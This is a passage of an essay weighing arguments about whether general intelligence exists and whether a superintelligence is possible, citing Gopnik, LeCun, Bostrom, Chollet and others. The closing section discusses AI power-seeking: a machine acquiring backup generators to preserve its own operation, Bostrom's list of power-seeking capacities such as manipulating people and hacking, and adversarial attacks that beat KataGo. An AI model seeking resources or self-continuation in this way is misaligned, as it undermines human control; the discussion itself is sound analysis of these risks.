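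*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a more realistic example. AIXI starts with no knowledge of roads, so nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving, but it would do better than Google's driving system at tasks unrelated to driving.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers nearly every domain that people care about, and one machine could surpass humans in all of those without also succeeding in environments designed to make it fail. Gopnik's examples of trade-offs would rule out such a machine only if being better than humans at one capacity forced it to be worse than humans at another.

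The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar reply in "We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned the Bitter Lesson" (2023), where he compared intelligence with strength. Lifting and punching use different muscles, and nobody thinks strength is a mysterious substance, but we can still say that Mike Tyson is stronger than most people's grandmothers. Alexander thinks predictions about much smarter machines only require intelligence to exist in this loose sense.

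Strength is a good comparison partly because it also involves trade-offs. It may be impossible to say whether a weightlifter or a rower is stronger, but both are stronger than a toddler. Similarly, we might be unable to rank two machines with different abilities but still be sure that both are more intelligent than we are.

Some people who reject the single-quantity view also call machines intelligent. In *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?* (Crockett, 2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google, says that intelligence isn't a single quantity but that current AI systems clearly have it. He thinks test scores correlate partly because brain damage affects many abilities at once. In his experience, the more brilliant people are in one area, the less likely they are to be well-rounded.

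That experience may reflect whom he meets. Suppose two skills are unrelated in the population, and an employer hires anyone whose ratings on the two add up to at least 12 out of 20. Someone with a 10 in one skill needs only a 2 in the other, while someone with a 6 needs another 6. Among the people hired, those who are better at one skill will tend to be worse at the other, even though neither skill interferes with the other.

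### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which critics of general intelligence often cite. According to the theorem, all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

Suppose we can open two of three boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize. There are eight possible arrangements. If all are equally likely, every way of choosing two boxes has a six in eight chance of finding at least one prize. Choosing the second box according to what was in the first doesn't help, because the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others. But if we know that there is exactly one prize and that it is never in box 1, opening boxes 2 and 3 always finds it, while opening boxes 1 and 2 finds it only half the time.

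The theorem therefore depends on treating all problems as equally likely, and if they were, nobody could learn anything. Legg and Hutter give the example of continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and gives 58 next. If every continuation were equally likely, people who answered 10 would do no better than people who answered 58. In the actual world, people who answer 10 do much better because simple patterns are common.

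Legg and Hutter say the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, which gives more weight to simple environments. They allow that another theorem might limit every agent a computer could run, but they knew of none. The existing theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions that suit its world, but not that such a learner must be narrow, since a few assumptions, such as that nearby things tend to be alike, help with a great many tasks.

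Chollet used the theorem in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017) to argue that intelligence is always specialised. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a stated range of tasks, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. So he accepts that we can measure intelligence, provided someone first chooses the range of tasks.

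The argument became public again in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In remarks quoted by Fast Company (2025), he said that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve. One of his examples was chess, which humans play badly compared with computers because they can't remember enough possible lines of play.

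Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but said that a brain could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also impressed that humans had invented chess, even though they play it imperfectly.

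LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that with limited memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but nearly all possible problems have no pattern to find and interest no one. Hassabis's claim about unlimited time and memory isn't much more useful, because real minds have neither.

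LeCun's view of humans leaves more room for superintelligence. If evolution specialised us for surviving in the physical world, and we are bad at chess and statistics, it should be easier for machines to surpass us at such things. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. That is close to what Bostrom means by superintelligence, except that it emphasises how fast the system learns. So someone can deny that general intelligence exists and still expect machines to surpass us in general.

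### Can scaling overcome trade-offs?

Goldfeder and colleagues think that the same system should not both predict how proteins fold and do the laundry. A system with finite energy that tries to learn infinitely many tasks can devote almost no energy to each. Even with a few tasks, training on one can worsen performance on another. They expect a specialised system to outperform a general one wherever resources are limited.

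A superintelligence has to outperform humans, but it doesn't have to outperform the best specialised machines. A general system might predict the shapes of proteins less accurately than AlphaFold, the DeepMind program built for that purpose, and still do it far better than any person. The list of tasks people care about is also finite.

The amount of computing a general system needs depends on how much its tasks have in common. Suppose learning any one task takes 1 unit of computing, and a share s of that computing goes to learning things useful for every task. Learning 100 tasks then takes s + 100(1 − s) units, because the system learns the shared part only once.

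| Share of learning common to all tasks | Computing needed for 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 50% | 50.5 |
| 90% | 10.9 |
| 99% | 2.0 |

Epoch AI estimates that the largest models of 2025 took more than 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-3 did in 2020. An increase of that size would be enough for all 100 tasks even if they had nothing in common. This calculation assumes that the tasks don't interfere with one another, which would be false if there were trade-offs between them. Even so, a shortage of resources alone is a weak reason to doubt that one system could do many things well.

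More resources or a better design can also move a trade-off curve outward, as a higher drift does in the model of speed and accuracy. A modern phone is faster than a desktop computer from 1995, has more memory and uses less power. Its designers still have to sacrifice some speed for longer battery life, but the phone remains better than the desktop on all three measures.

Kelly objected that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, and that specialised machines will always outperform a general-purpose one. That seems right for machines of similar cost built around the same time, but it doesn't follow that humans will outperform the general-purpose machine.

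### Dividing the work

A system can also avoid some conflicts by changing its settings between tasks, or by containing parts with different settings. Goldfeder and colleagues describe models that send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. They accept that a system that did both kinds of folding could match a specialist at proteins if it specialised internally. They count this as a victory for specialisation, but a user would still find the system good at both jobs, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as one system.

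Gopnik's own account of childhood describes such a solution, which Gopnik thinks may be the key to human innovation. If so, the conflict between exploring and exploiting hasn't stopped humans as a species from becoming very good at both.

When adults need a new idea, they can't go back to thinking as they did at four. A machine could divide the work more easily because developers can keep the original version of the model alongside the trained one.

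They can also run many explorers at once. If each has an independent 10% chance of finding a better method in a week, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. All the other copies can then use the discovery.

However, copies of the same model may search in the same places. If all ten try exactly the same things, their combined chance is still 10%. Developers could give them different training or starting points, but copies with less in common might find it harder to use one another's results. Gopnik's reply to Hillis, that a machine which inherited everything might search too narrowly, also applies here.

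Copies also have to coordinate. If 10% of a project consists of steps that must be done in sequence, ten copies can finish it about five times as fast as one, a hundred copies can finish it about nine times as fast, and no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast. The copies also have to check one another's work and settle disagreements. Human organisations lose time to coordination too, and programs that share a memory may lose less. Coordination limits how far a group of machines can exceed one machine, but that limit could still be above human level.

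A stronger objection is that some capacities may be useful only when combined in a single mind. A researcher who knows a field well may notice that an odd result solves an old problem. If one program detects odd results and another has information about the old problems, neither may make the connection. The expert program might also reject a good idea from the explorer because its expectations are too strong, like an adult who sees a four-year-old use two blocks on the blicket machine and assumes that one would have been enough.

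This problem is smaller when events soon show who was right. Suppose a system begins by trusting two copies equally, then uses Bayes' rule to shift its trust towards whichever has predicted better. However long the sequence of events, the probability the system gave to the whole sequence will be at least half of what the better copy gave. The system therefore loses little by including both an open-minded learner and one with strong expectations. But the method needs predictions that can be scored, so it would help little with deciding which research will matter in 30 years. For such decisions, the combined system may have to rely on somebody's judgement.

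Trade-offs make it harder to build a system that is good at everything, and may determine its design. To show that building one is impossible, Gopnik would need to identify two important capacities that can't be divided between stages, parts or copies of a system, and show that no design could exceed humans at both.

### Does intelligence bring power?

Gopnik denies that a more intelligent system would seek ever more power, arguing that more intelligent species tend to be more cooperative and that animals generally try to keep their conditions stable. But those animals' social bonds evolved through natural selection, and a machine with a different history might have none, or might cooperate only with copies of itself.

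Her view of care also suggests that good goals don't come automatically with intelligence. In the 2024 interview, which Doug Belshaw quotes, she says that humans have always had a version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems share our goals. She describes every generation of children as a new set of intelligences in a new environment, and caregiving as one way to help them acquire the right goals. If intelligence made people cooperative, children wouldn't need this help.

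LeCun makes a more defensible claim when he says, in The Decoder's account of the podcast, "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate." In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom similarly argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. But he added that resources and survival help with most goals, so a machine could seek them without wanting to dominate.

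Even a machine whose only goal is stability might do this. Suppose its goal is to keep its power on, and each backup generator fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. Two generators give it a 99% chance of having power, and six give it 99.9999%. If the goal requires only a 99% chance, the machine stops at two, much as Gopnik's brine shrimp stops when it has enough food. If the goal is the highest possible chance, the machine always has a reason to build another generator. Whether the machine stops depends on how its designers specify the goal, and making it more intelligent wouldn't turn one of these goals into the other.

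A system may also need very few capacities to become dangerous. Bostrom lists six that would be especially useful to a machine seeking power: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. A machine that was excellent at planning and persuasion could get people to do what it couldn't do itself. It wouldn't need to be good with children or at thinking of new uses for everyday objects, so people would have little reason to feel safer if being good at planning made it worse at those things.

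Sotos (2021) uses the word "savant" in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* for software that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains. Sotos argues that danger depends mainly on what a mind is connected to. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he could kill a million people in two years because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus. He could not have done so if he had lived in Switzerland. Snakes have tiny brains but kill about 100,000 people a year. Gopnik's comparison of AI with electricity supports the same point, since electricity has no intelligence but burned down houses, and people made it safe through elaborate regulation.

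Sotos also calculates how much danger a superintelligence would add. If N people could each end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, the median time until it happens is:

ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 people and a probability of one in a million each, this is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence no more likely to do it than one of those people shortens the time by 28 days.

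This tells us little about superintelligence, because the result depends on the probability we give the machine. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance per year, equivalent to about 50,000 extra people. By the same method, the median time would fall from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that the world is likely to have 50,000 people with this ability before it has such a machine. If so, savant software in human hands is the more urgent danger, but that is a claim about biotechnology and doesn't show whether intelligence brings power.

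There are better reasons to doubt that intelligence brings power quickly. Kelly argues that many problems require slow experiments, and calls the belief that thinking alone can solve them "thinkism." A machine can't learn how a drug affects people over ten years without running a trial for that long or finding a reliable substitute for it. Sotos similarly argues that when a plan needs physical supplies, people have time to interfere while the machine obtains them.

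Chollet also argued in 2017 that people with extremely high IQs seldom achieve anything exceptional, because circumstances limit what a mind can do. This is decent evidence about differences between people but weaker evidence about machines, because people differ much less from one another than from chimpanzees, and people decide what happens to chimpanzees' forests.

Trade-offs could still help people defend themselves against a machine that was superb at some things if it had serious weaknesses elsewhere. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it didn't play Go well in general. It led KataGo into blunders that a decent human player would avoid, and human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way.

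These blunders show that KataGo's abilities are uneven, not necessarily that there is a trade-off between them, so more training might remove the blunders without making KataGo worse at anything. KataGo's developers did train it against the attack, but in 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues found new attacks that beat the improved versions.
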